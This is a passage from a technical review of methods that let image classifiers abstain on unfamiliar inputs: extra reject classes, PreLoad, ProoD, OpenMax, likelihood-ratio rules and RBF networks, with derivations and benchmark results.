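If any logit rises without limit, so does $S$, and the uncertainty tends to zero. But the probability need not become extreme. If the two logits rise at rates of 9 and 1, then at distance 100 the probability of the first class is 0.90 and the uncertainty is below 0.01. This may explain why Grefsrud and colleagues found noisy probabilities of around 0.9 on the first dataset, mostly with almost no uncertainty. The network outputs no evidence for either class, with a probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.29, only if both logits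 fall, and nothing in the design ensures that they do.

The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 and high uncertainty at the distant points, for both datasets and every size of training set. Like Bartlett and Wegkamp's classifier with a Gaussian similarity measure, it relies on similarities to the training points that fade with distance, so its mean logit returns to zero and its variance returns to the value set before training. The infinite-feature method gives the same result because its mean logit keeps growing but its variance grows faster.

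The mixture model also gave high uncertainty far from the training data, but its probabilities drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training set grew. Grefsrud and colleagues attribute this drift to numerical errors or a flaw in the implementation.

In a further test, they made the two classes statistically identical, so there was nothing to learn. Far from the training data, the probabilities from the ensembles and dropout now varied widely with the direction and the training settings. This supports the view that the earlier agreement came from a shared trend in the data. Evidential learning gave the correct probability of 0.5 for some settings, but with an uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process also gave 0.5, but its uncertainty shrank towards zero everywhere as the training set grew, because the tuning procedure had set its variance to almost zero. In both cases, a user who thresholded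 the uncertainty would have accepted inputs that thresholding the probability would have correctly rejected.

Some settings made the ReLU networks less certain far from the training data, but those networks were less accurate on familiar data. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which is bounded, gave probabilities of around 0.8 and some uncertainty on far-away inputs, though not consistently.

Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing from three small datasets, and they didn't test Laplace approximations. Their results are still strong evidence against relying on ensembles, since a two-dimensional problem with thousands of examples ought to be an easy case.

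### Ordinary unfamiliar images

On OOD images that nobody has scaled up, the results are more mixed. Kristiadi and colleagues report the FPR95 of several methods, averaged over five OOD test sets for each training set:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
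| Infinite features, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| Infinite features, also tuned on noise | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The ensemble accepted fewer OOD images than a single network on MNIST and SVHN, but more on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on CIFAR-100. Last-layer Laplace improved on plain confidence in all four cases, usually by a few percentage points. It also takes little compute. In the group's first paper, classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the plain network, 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace and 151 seconds with the all-layer method.

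The infinite-feature rows use an extended version of the method. Photographs differ little in their distance from the origin in pixel space, so this version also adds variance according to how unusual the image's features are in the network's hidden layers. The last row uses the kind of smoothed noise that Hein and colleagues used for training. It has the lowest FPR95 throughout, but its probabilities on familiar images are slightly less accurate.

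Even the best method accepts 63% of the OOD images on CIFAR-100. Disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar object only if the networks respond to it differently. Training on cats but not dogs does little to teach a network what distinguishes the two, so networks trained this way may well all repeat the confusion that Li and colleagues found in one network.

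## Learning to reject: an extra class or a separate reject output

Ensembles and Bayesian networks still base the decision to abstain on the probabilities of the known classes. A network can instead have an output used only for rejection, either a separate output or an extra class. A separate output produces one number per input, and the classifier abstains when that number is low. This output is usually trained on familiar data alone. An extra class, often called "none of these", has its own logit in the softmax alongside the known classes, and training it requires examples of OOD inputs.

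### A separate output that learns where the classifier errs

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, train a classifier $h$ and a rejection function $r$ together for binary classification with labels −1 and +1. The sign of $h(x)$ gives the class, and the model rejects $x$ when $r(x) \le 0$. The loss is 1 if the model accepts $x$ and misclassifies it, a penalty $c$ if it rejects $x$, and 0 otherwise. Bartlett and Wegkamp's margin rule is the special case $r(x) = |h(x)| - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the threshold.

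A one-input example shows why a separate $r$ can help. Suppose the best linear predictor is $h(x) = x - \theta$, but the inputs worth rejecting are all those below some other point $\eta$. A margin rule can only reject a band centred on $\theta$, whereas $r(x) = x - \eta$ rejects exactly the right inputs. To make training practical, Cortes and colleagues replace the loss with a convex one,

$$\max\Big(1+\tfrac12\big(r(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\; c\Big(1-\frac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\; 0\Big),$$

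where the first term penalises accepting an input that $h$ gets wrong and the second penalises rejection. They prove that the functions with the smallest expected loss make the same decisions as Chow's rule.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, brought the idea to deep networks. Rabanser calls it the first work to tackle selective classification by changing the architecture. The embedding feeds a normal softmax output and a selection output $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier answers when $g(x)$ is above 0.5. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on training example $i$, $\bar g$ for the average of $g$ and $\tau$ for the target coverage, the network minimises

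$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max(0,\ \tau-\bar g)^2.$$

The first term is the selective risk, and the second stops the network from lowering this risk by rejecting nearly everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv also use a third output, only in training, that has to classify every example. Without it, the network would concentrate on an easy subset before it had learned good features.

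On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's error rate at 80% coverage was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for a threshold on plain confidence. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. Coverage on new images missed its target (80.2% instead of 75%), so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold afterwards on held-out images, which don't need labels.

All these gains are on familiar data. The selection output $g$ consists of a ReLU layer followed by a single unit with a sigmoid, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Far enough along a ray, it therefore equals $\sigma(s\alpha + a)$ for some slope $s$ and constant $a$. As $\alpha$ grows, $g$ tends to 1 if $s$ is positive, so the classifier accepts the input, and to 0 if $s$ is negative, so it abstains. Neither loss has a term for inputs from outside the training distribution, and Cortes and colleagues explicitly assume that test points come from that distribution.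 The sign of $s$ is therefore a by-product of learning which familiar inputs the classifier gets wrong.

That by-product may well have the wrong sign. Errors tend to cluster where classes meet, so $g$ should be low near a class boundary and rise away from it. If $g$ keeps rising past the edge of the data, the classifier accepts everything beyond. For example, the function $r(x) = x - \eta$ rejects every input to the left of $\eta$, however far, and accepts every input to the right.

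Cortes and colleagues based some of their algorithms on similarities to training examples rather than on ReLU networks. If $r$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian similarities, it approaches zero far from the training examples, and zero is the threshold between accepting and rejecting. In any given direction, the sign of $r$ far away depends on the weight of the training example farthest out in that direction, unless the user subtracts a small constant from $r$ to make it negative there.

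### An extra class is one more straight line

Cortes and colleagues stress that "reject" is not a class in their setting, because no input carries that label. To train an extra class, the researcher collects OOD examples and labels them all as class $K+1$. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) did this for photographs of plant diseases, adding a sixth output to a five-class network. It describes the result as an upper bound of sorts on what is achievable, since the method assumes that the user knows the OOD distribution in advance. Adding the class also tends to disrupt the features of a network already trained for the task, so training started again from general ImageNet weights.

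An extra class with the score $\max_k f_k(x) - r(x)$ would make the same decisions as a separate reject output $r(x)$, because it would have the highest score exactly when $r(x)$ is negative. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that the losses for the two designs coincide only under a constraint of this kind, which ties the extra score to the maximum of the others. An ordinary extra class has no such constraint. Its logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, like any other logit, so it too is linear along any given direction far from the data.

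Hein and colleagues' theorem then applies to all $K+1$ outputs. The network assigns almost all the probability to one of them, which is harmless if that one is the reject class. The classifier abstains in every direction only if the reject class has the steepest slope in every region that extends to infinity. Vernekar and colleagues recommend an extra class for this reason, but acknowledge they can't guarantee that training will produce such slopes.

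An extra class may work better far from the training data than training a network to be unsure on OOD examples, as in outlier exposure. Outlier exposure keeps confidence low far away only if the steepest slopes tie or very nearly tie. The extra class only has to be steeper than the others, which is a much easier condition to meet. Suppose class $A$ has the higher logit at the edge of the familiar data and the reject class has the higher logit at OOD examples slightly farther out. The reject logit must have risen relative to class $A$'s in between, and its lead will probably keep growing unless a hidden unit switches on or off farther out.

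Vernekar and colleagues compared a network trained to be unsure on OOD examples with one that had a reject class. The data had two inputs and two classes, which were round clouds of points with centres 20 units apart. They placed the OOD training examples close around the clouds, then tested the networks over a square reaching 50 units from the centre in each direction. The network trained to be unsure was highly confident at many distant points, while the one with a reject class rejected them. When the OOD training examples instead filled the whole square, both methods worked.

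A modest number of points can surround the data in two dimensions, but an image with 3,072 pixel values has far too many directions to cover. Even in two dimensions, the method of finding the points matters. Vernekar and colleagues also tried a generative network meant to produce examples along the edge of the data, but it left parts of the edge uncovered.

Suppose the OOD examples for the one-input network with classes $A$, $B$ and $C$ all lie to the right of the data, leaving a gap on the left, and training produces the extra logit $3h_1 - 2$. This logit exceeds that of $A$ for all $x > 3$. To the left of −1, $h_1$ is zero, so the extra logit stays at −2 while the logit of $B$ grows without limit as $x$ decreases. The classifier therefore rejects $x = 1{,}000$ but answers $B$ at $x = -1{,}000$.

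### PreLoad: an extra logit that grows with the square

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, by Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, proposes an extra class that doesn't depend on having the right slope. The method is called PreLoad, for "producing larger logits away from data". With $\phi_j(x)$ for the values of the embedding, the extra logit is

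$$f_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0.$$

Writing each weight as $w_j = e^{v_j}$ and training $v_j$ keeps the weights positive. The other logits are unchanged. The network trains on labelled familiar images and on OOD images labelled $K+1$, and it rejects an input when the extra class has the highest probability.

The proof starts from the last linear region on the ray, where every embedding value is a straight line in the distance, $\phi_j(\alpha x) = u_j\alpha + d_j$. The logit of a known class is a weighted sum of these lines, so it grows at most in proportion to $\alpha$. The extra logit is

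$$\sum_j w_j (u_j\alpha + d_j)^2 + b = \Big(\sum_j w_j u_j^2\Big)\alpha^2 + \text{terms of lower order}.$$

Since every $w_j$ is positive, the terms cannot cancel, and the coefficient of $\alpha^2$ is positive if any $u_j$ is nonzero. The extra logit then grows faster than all the others, so its softmax probability tends to 1. Any higher even power would also work.

At least one embedding value must therefore keep growing. Rashid and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all the $u_j$ are different. The argument doesn't need this assumption, which can easily fail in a ReLU embedding because any two units that are off both have $u_j = 0$. If all the $u_j$ are zero, every logit settles at a constant. A second theorem in the paper also covers this case, but it only shows that confidence in a known class stays below 1. The confidence could still approach 0.98, which would pass a threshold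 of 0.9.

The proof also doesn't establish where the extra class's logit becomes the largest. If the steepest known logit grows at rate $s$ and the coefficient of $\alpha^2$ is $q$, the extra class's logit overtakes it at a distance of roughly $s/q$, which can be large. The table gives logits for the one-input network with the earlier one-sided extra class and with a PreLoad logit of $0.1(h_1^2 + h_2^2)$.

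| Input $x$ | Highest known logit | Ordinary extra logit, $3h_1-2$ | PreLoad logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 ($A$) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8 ($A$) | 10 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 20 ($A$) | 28 | 10 |
| 25 | 48 ($A$) | 70 | 57.6 |
| −25 | 48 ($B$) | −2 | 57.6 |

PreLoad rejects inputs that are far enough away in both directions, but its logit overtakes $A$'s only at $x = 21$. At $x = 11$, far outside the training range of −2 to 2, confidence in $A$ is still above 0.9999. A weight ten times as large would move the crossing to $x = 3$, but would also lower the confidence at the familiar input $x = 2$ from 0.64 to 0.56. At middle distances, PreLoad depends on its OOD training examples just as an ordinary extra class does.

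### Noise scaled by 10,000

Rashid and colleagues tested the guarantee on two kinds of far-away input. One is uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, and the other is a noise image moved 10,000 units in a random direction, which makes many of its values negative. Each table cell gives FPR95 for scaled noise, then for random directions, averaged over five training runs. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

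| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 56.6 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 85.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Outlier exposure, fine-tuned | 99.0 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.3 / 93.1 | 100.0 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Same, with worst-case outliers | 56.8 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
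| Energy training, fine-tuned | 100.0 / 100.0 | 38.4 / 81.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Ordinary extra class | 0.0 / 99.9 | 53.5 / 100.0 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 20.0 / 40.0 | 20.0 / 20.0 |
| Density model on the embedding | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| PreLoad, either version | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

PreLoad was perfect whether it trained from scratch or started from a finished classifier. Plain confidence accepted nearly everything. The paper gives both 99.8% and 92.8% as its acceptance rate for SVHN in random directions, and the lower figure is easier to reconcile with the reported AUROC of 0.199. Energy training, which teaches a network to give OOD images a low energy score, had an AUROC of 0.000 on four of the five datasets. Essentially every noise image there scored higher than every familiar one,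 as we would expect if the highest logit rises without limit.

Rashid and colleagues also tested the ordinary extra class, taken from *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021). Their results suggest that the same method on the same data either works or fails completely, depending on the random start of training. On CIFAR-10 its FPR95 for scaled noise is 20.0%, with an error bar of 20.0. If one run in five accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none, the mean would be 20% and the standard error exactly 20 points. Two failed runs would give 40% and 24.5 points, the figures reported for random directions on CIFAR-10. The 80% on SVHN, again with an error bar of 20, fits four failures in five. A user would therefore have to test each trained network individually.

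The other weakness appears on MNIST, where the extra class rejected all the scaled uniform noise but accepted almost everything in random directions. Uniform noise has only positive values, as images do, so training on OOD images may have produced the right slopes in those directions without constraining the slopes in others.

Both tests use a single multiplier, so the zeros for PreLoad don't reveal how far out the extra class takes over.

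### The same methods on ordinary images

For more realistic inputs, Rashid and colleagues averaged FPR95 over six OOD test sets per dataset, two of which consist of unscaled noise images.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 10.9% | 70.6% | 23.7% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 5.5% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
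| Outlier exposure, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 31.7% | 1.6% | 20.0% | 70.6% |
| Same, with worst-case outliers | 4.3% | 20.7% | 1.3% | 15.1% | 54.3% |
| Energy training, fine-tuned | 8.4% | 14.5% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary extra class | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Density model on the embedding | 47.7% | 35.1% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| PreLoad | 6.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 8.4% | 12.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% | 39.5% |

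PreLoad and the ordinary extra class perform about equally well here, so squaring the embedding makes little difference on ordinary images. Both beat outlier exposure by a wide margin on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100.

The comparison with plain confidence is uneven because plain confidence and the density model used only the familiar training images, while all the other methods also trained on 300,000 random photographs from the web. The averages also include a hard case in which neither the ordinary extra class nor PreLoad beat plain confidence. When a CIFAR-100 network had to reject CIFAR-10 photographs, FPR95 was 79.2% for plain confidence, 79.4% for the ordinary extra class and 80.5% for PreLoad. When a CIFAR-10 network had to reject CIFAR-100 photographs, FPR95 was 58.8% for plain confidence, 26.5% for the ordinary extra class and 27.3% for PreLoad.

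An extra class can also lower the network's accuracy on its main task. On CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped from 77.3% to 73.6% with the ordinary extra class and to 71.9% with PreLoad, but only to 77.1% with outlier exposure. Fine-tuning an already trained classifier with PreLoad kept accuracy at 76.8% but lost a good part of the improvement in detection.

### Fixing the sign of a separate output

A separate reject output can have a far-away guarantee as well, and it needs no squares. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, train a second, smaller network $g$ to tell familiar images from OOD images. With $p_{\text{in}}(x) = \sigma(g(x))$ for its estimate that $x$ is familiar, the final probability of class $k$ is

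$$p_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-p_{\text{in}}(x)\big).$$

When $p_{\text{in}}$ is near zero, all classes get nearly the same probability, however high the main network's confidence is. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.9, the classifier always abstains when $p_{\text{in}}$ is below about 0.89.

The ProoD method forces all the last-layer weights of $g$ to be negative. The last hidden layer uses ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, so $g$ can only fall as those outputs grow. If at least one output keeps growing along a ray, $g$ tends to minus infinity and confidence tends to $1/K$. A linear decrease is enough because $g$ only has to fall below a fixed value, whereas the logit of an extra class has to grow faster than the steepest known logit.

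The condition is the same as for PreLoad, and Meinke and colleagues looked for directions that violate it. They used a gradient search to look for 100 directions in which $g$ stays high, but $p_{\text{in}}$ still fell to zero in all of them. They did find the exception in GOOD, an older network that another method had trained for certified low confidence on OOD images. In every distant region they examined, all the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off, and its confidence stayed low.

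ProoD's second network is poor at recognising ordinary OOD images by itself. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was 0.629 on CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.726 on house numbers. Combining it with a main network trained with outlier exposure raised these to 0.898 and 0.983, compared with 0.911 and 0.973 for outlier exposure alone. Nearly all the performance on real images comes from outlier exposure, while the second network provides the guarantee. Accuracy was 94.99%, almost the same as the 95.01% of plain training. Both networks needed OOD training images, which came from the OpenImages collection.

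The second network also provides a certified limit on confidence near each OOD image when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 0.01. This guarantees an AUROC of only 0.461 for CIFAR-100 photographs. Outlier exposure provides no such guarantee, and attacks reduced its AUROC to 0.009.

### OpenMax: an "unknown" class without OOD examples

Bendale and Boult, who introduced OpenMax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, objected to collecting OOD examples at all because "it is impossible to train with all possible examples of unknown objects". *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes OpenMax as the first deep open-set classifier to work without OOD examples.

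OpenMax adds an unknown class after training, using the distances between the input's logit vector and each class's average logit vector. For each of the top few classes, it converts the distance into a probability that the input is an outlier, and removes a larger share of the class's logit when that probability is higher. The unknown class's logit is the sum of the removed amounts. OpenMax then applies the softmax to all $K+1$ logits and rejects the input if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

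With Euclidean distance, the outlier probability tends to 1 as the logits grow. In the one-input network at $x = 5$, the logits of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 8, −4 and 1. If OpenMax revises only the top class and moves its whole logit to the unknown class, the logits become 0, −4 and 1, with 8 for the unknown class. The unknown class then gets a probability above 0.99, so the large logit that made the network overconfident now leads to rejection.

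This only works if the top logit is positive. Subtracting 12 from all three logits leaves the original softmax unchanged but makes them −4, −16 and −11. When OpenMax removes the top logit, $A$'s logit rises to 0 and the unknown class gets −4, so the classifier predicts $A$ with a probability of about 0.98. OpenMax therefore fails in the directions where all logits fall, which are the directions where a classifier using the energy score abstains. Since ordinary training tends to make the highest logit rise, OpenMax probably abstains in most directions.

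On images, Bendale and Boult rely on the pattern of logits across related classes. A photo of a real hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish. An artificial image designed to produce high confidence in "hammerhead" usually doesn't, so its logit vector lies far from the class average. They concede that an unknown species of shark may produce a vector close enough to the average to be accepted, so OpenMax also keeps a confidence threshold. The survey adds that OpenMax does not improve the features.

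Researchers still build on this approach. *COSTARR* (2025) calls OpenMax the foundational work for adapting deep networks to unknown classes. Like OpenMax, it works on an already trained network, and it compares each input with the centres of the known classes to recover information that other methods ignore. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) includes OpenMax among its baselines, along with the newer methods PostMax and GHOST. According to *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), methods that rely on distances to class centres can misclassify unknown inputs with high confidence when the inputs' features fall within or near the dense regions of a known class.

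## Adding a test of how familiar the input is

The repairs so far change the network's weights, its outputs or the number of networks. Another option is to estimate separately how familiar an input is and use that estimate alongside the chance of error when deciding whether to reject it. According to decision theory, these are the two quantities needed when OOD inputs are expected.

### The best rule when OOD inputs are expected

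Chow's rule assumes that every input comes from the training distribution. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a replacement for when a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD. Let $p_I(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs at $x$ and $p_O(x)$ the density of OOD inputs. The loss is $\varepsilon_1$ for rejecting a familiar input, $\varepsilon_2$ for answering an OOD input, and $\varepsilon_3$ for rejecting an OOD input, with $\varepsilon_3 < \varepsilon_2$. As before, $r(x)$ is the conditional risk, which equals the chance of error on a familiar input if every error has a loss of 1.

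At a given $x$, the expected costs are in proportion to

$$\text{answer: } (1-\pi)\,p_I\,r + \pi\,p_O\,\varepsilon_2, \qquad \text{reject: } (1-\pi)\,p_I\,\varepsilon_1 + \pi\,p_O\,\varepsilon_3.$$

Dividing both by $(1-\pi)\,p_I$ shows that answering is at least as cheap when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) \;\le\; \varepsilon_1, \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}.$$

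The new quantity $g$ is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the input is under the OOD distribution than under the training distribution. If $\pi$ is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's. If the training distribution has zero density at $x$, then $g$ is infinite and the classifier rejects.

The paper illustrates the rule with three classes and a single number as input. The classes' inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on −1, 1 and 3, and make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the familiar data. A quarter of all inputs are OOD and follow a normal distribution with variance 0.2, also centred on 3. With $\varepsilon_1=0.3$, $\varepsilon_2=1$ and $\varepsilon_3=0$, the score is $r+g/3$ and the limit is 0.3. The last two columns show what changes if the OOD variance is 100.

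| Input $x$ | Chance of error $r$ | Chow's rule | Score, narrow OOD | Decision | Score, wide OOD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | answer | 0.12 | answer | 0.21 | answer |
| 0 | 0.51 | reject | 0.51 | reject | 0.59 | reject |
| 3 | 0.09 | answer | 1.78 | reject | 0.17 | answer |
| 10 | under 0.001 | answer | under 0.001 | answer | about $3\times10^9$ | reject |

Chow's rule rejects only the input at 0, where two classes overlap. The new rule also rejects the input at 3 when OOD inputs cluster there.

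The last row shows that even the best rule doesn't always abstain on inputs far from the familiar data. With the narrow OOD distribution, an input at 10 is extremely improbable, but if one occurs, it is far more likely to come from the third class than to be OOD. With the wide one, the rule rejects every input above about 4.6. The rule abstains at great distances only if the OOD density falls more slowly than the familiar density. That is a natural assumption about faulty sensors and corrupted data, but it may not hold.

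A user who can't specify the costs can instead set a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of OOD inputs to accept. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule again compares $r+\mu g$ with a threshold, for some constant $\mu$. In their example with the narrow distribution, they required the classifier to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. No threshold on $r$ alone met both requirements. Using only $g$ met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted familiar inputs, and the best combination of $r$ and $g$ reduced that to 13.3%. AUROC was 0.88 for both $g$ alone and the best combination, so it didn't reflect the lower error rate.

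### Why confidence cannot supply the likelihood ratio

With a loss of 1 for each error, the rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold that depends on the input. In the example above, the classifier answers if the probability of the most likely class is at least $0.7+g(x)/3$. Once $g$ exceeds 0.9, the threshold is above 1, so the classifier rejects the input however confident it is. A ReLU network's near-certainty far from the data would then do no harm, provided something else supplies $g$.

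The softmax output can't measure how familiar an input is, because it estimates the probability of each class given the input and has no term for how common the input is. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that confidence thresholds can therefore fail badly when the OOD inputs belong to a class missing from the training data. Suppose a clinic's network was trained only on photographs of moles and warts, and patients also send photographs of insect bites. One photograph has true probabilities of 0.90 for mole, 0.10 for wart and 0 for bite. Another has 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. A perfectly trained network outputs the probabilities of mole and wart given that the photograph shows one of the two, so it gives 0.90 and 0.10 for both photographs. No confidence threshold can separate them, although the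 second has a 0.90 probability of showing a bite.

Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that the best rule in this setting can be written as rejecting inputs whose confidence is *above* a threshold, which they call the precise opposite of the usual rule. The reversal arises because the network's confidence equals the true probability of the top known class divided by the total probability of all known classes. If the missing class is likely, that total is small, and dividing by it inflates the confidence. But the threshold differs from input to input and depends on the true probabilities, so the result doesn't give users a practical rule for rejecting confident answers.

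### Learning both quantities

Researchers call the combined task selective classification with OOD detection, or SCOD. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved that a learner can't solve it from familiar data alone if the guarantee has to hold for every possible OOD distribution. In the table above, the familiar data are the same in both scenarios, yet the best rule rejects 3 and answers 10 in one and does the reverse in the other. A learner with only familiar data can't distinguish the two scenarios, however much of that data it has. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that make an assumption about OOD inputs or collect examples of them.

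Their own method, POSCOD, uses a set of known familiar inputs and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, which a user could record while the classifier is in service. A small model learns to tell the two sets apart from the embedding $\phi$. Because the mixture also contains familiar inputs, even a very typical one could have come from either set. POSCOD therefore models the probability that an input came from the familiar set as

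$$\frac{1}{1+a+e^{u(x)}}, \qquad u(x)=\theta^\top\phi(x)+b,$$

where the learned constant $a\ge 0$ keeps the probability at or below $1/(1+a)$. The estimate of $g$ is then proportional to $e^{u}$, and the method adds it to one minus the confidence.

On ImageNet with five OOD collections, Franc and colleagues measured a combined risk that gives errors and accepted OOD images equal weight. They averaged it over all possible shares of familiar images that the classifier accepts. The average ranged from 9.4% to 17.5% for plain confidence, from 12.7% to 16.7% for the estimated likelihood ratio alone, and from 4.2% to 7.4% for the two together. Combining them reduced the risk by a large amount, but POSCOD was trained on other images from the same OOD collections, while plain confidence used none.

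POSCOD is not guaranteed to reject inputs far from the data. In a ReLU network, $u$ eventually becomes linear as the input moves away from the data in a fixed direction. If its slope is positive, the estimate of $g$ grows without limit and the classifier rejects. If the slope is negative, both this estimate and the estimated chance of error tend to zero, and the classifier answers. The outcome depends on a learned slope, as it does for a separate reject output.

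An older SCOD method, SIRC, by Xia and Bouganis, multiplies the two signals. It rejects when

$$(1-\text{confidence})\,\big(1+e^{-b(t-a)}\big)$$

is large, where $t$ is a second score that should be low for OOD images, and $a$ and $b$ are constants set on familiar data. Both SCOD papers point out that a product of this form differs from the optimal sum. The difference matters far from the data, where the first factor shrinks towards zero exponentially. One version of SIRC uses the L1 norm for $t$, which is the sum of the absolute values in the embedding. If the embedding keeps growing, so does $t$. The second factor then tends to 1, the product tends to zero, and the classifier answers. Another version uses how far the embedding lies outside the main directions of the training embeddings. Its second factor can grow exponentially, so the result depends on which factor changes faster. A sum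 avoids this contest because the estimated chance of error can't fall below zero. Any familiarity term that grows without limit eventually forces a rejection.

When only familiar training data is available, Narasimhan and colleagues proposed adding an existing OOD score to the confidence, following the form of the optimal rule. The result depends heavily on that score. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, they report the area under a curve of combined risk, where lower is better and accepted OOD images count three times as much as errors. With house numbers as the OOD images, the area was 0.318 for plain confidence, 0.270 for SIRC and 0.204 for the sum. SIRC and the sum used the same OOD score. With photographs of textures, the areas were 0.350, 0.355 and 0.461, in the same order.

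### A classifier whose confidence fades with distance

Some classifiers need no extra test far from the data. Hein and colleagues followed their theorem about ReLU networks with a positive one about radial basis function (RBF) networks. An RBF network computes a similarity $s_l$ between the input and each of the $N$ training examples $x_l$. The logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of these similarities:

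$$s_l(x) = e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}, \qquad f_k(x) = \alpha_{k1}\,s_1(x) + \dots + \alpha_{kN}\,s_N(x).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades. Let $d$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $\alpha$ be the largest value of $\sum_l|\alpha_{rl}-\alpha_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes $r$ and $k$. The theorem states that every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

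$$d^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}.$$

The proof bounds the difference between any two logits. No training example is closer than $d$, so every similarity is at most $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, and therefore

$$|f_r(x)-f_k(x)| \le \alpha\, e^{-\gamma d^2} \le \log(1+K\epsilon).$$

The second inequality is the distance condition rearranged. The probability of class $k$ is $1/\sum_r e^{f_r-f_k}$. Each of the $K$ terms in the sum lies between $1/(1+K\epsilon)$ and $1+K\epsilon$, so

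$$\frac{1}{K(1+K\epsilon)} \;\le\; p_k(x) \;\le\; \frac{1+K\epsilon}{K} = \frac1K+\epsilon.$$

The lower limit is at least $1/K-\epsilon$, because $(1-K\epsilon)(1+K\epsilon)$ is at most 1.

With $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=10$, ten classes and $\epsilon=0.01$, the inner logarithm is $\log 1.1\approx0.0953$. The condition becomes $d^2\ge\log(104.9)\approx4.65$, so $d$ must be at least about 2.2. Beyond that distance, confidence is at most 0.11. For a reject threshold of 0.9, $\epsilon$ can be as large as 0.8, and the classifier abstains on everything farther than about 1.2 from its nearest training example. The size of the weights hardly matters, since raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 1,000 only increases the first distance to about 3.0.

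Unlike the ReLU theorem, which has exceptions, the guarantee holds for every input and in every direction. Gaussian processes also rely on a similarity to the training data that fades with distance, which is why their predicted probability reverted to 0.5 in the comparison by Grefsrud and colleagues.

For photographs, however, distance between pixel values is a poor measure of familiarity. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 at each of its 3,072 values moves it a distance of $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$. With $\gamma=1$ and no other training image nearby, the classifier would reject the brighter image. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.01 would prevent this, but it raises the rejection distance from 2.2 to about 22, equivalent to a change of 0.39 at every value. Hein and colleagues call achieving a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

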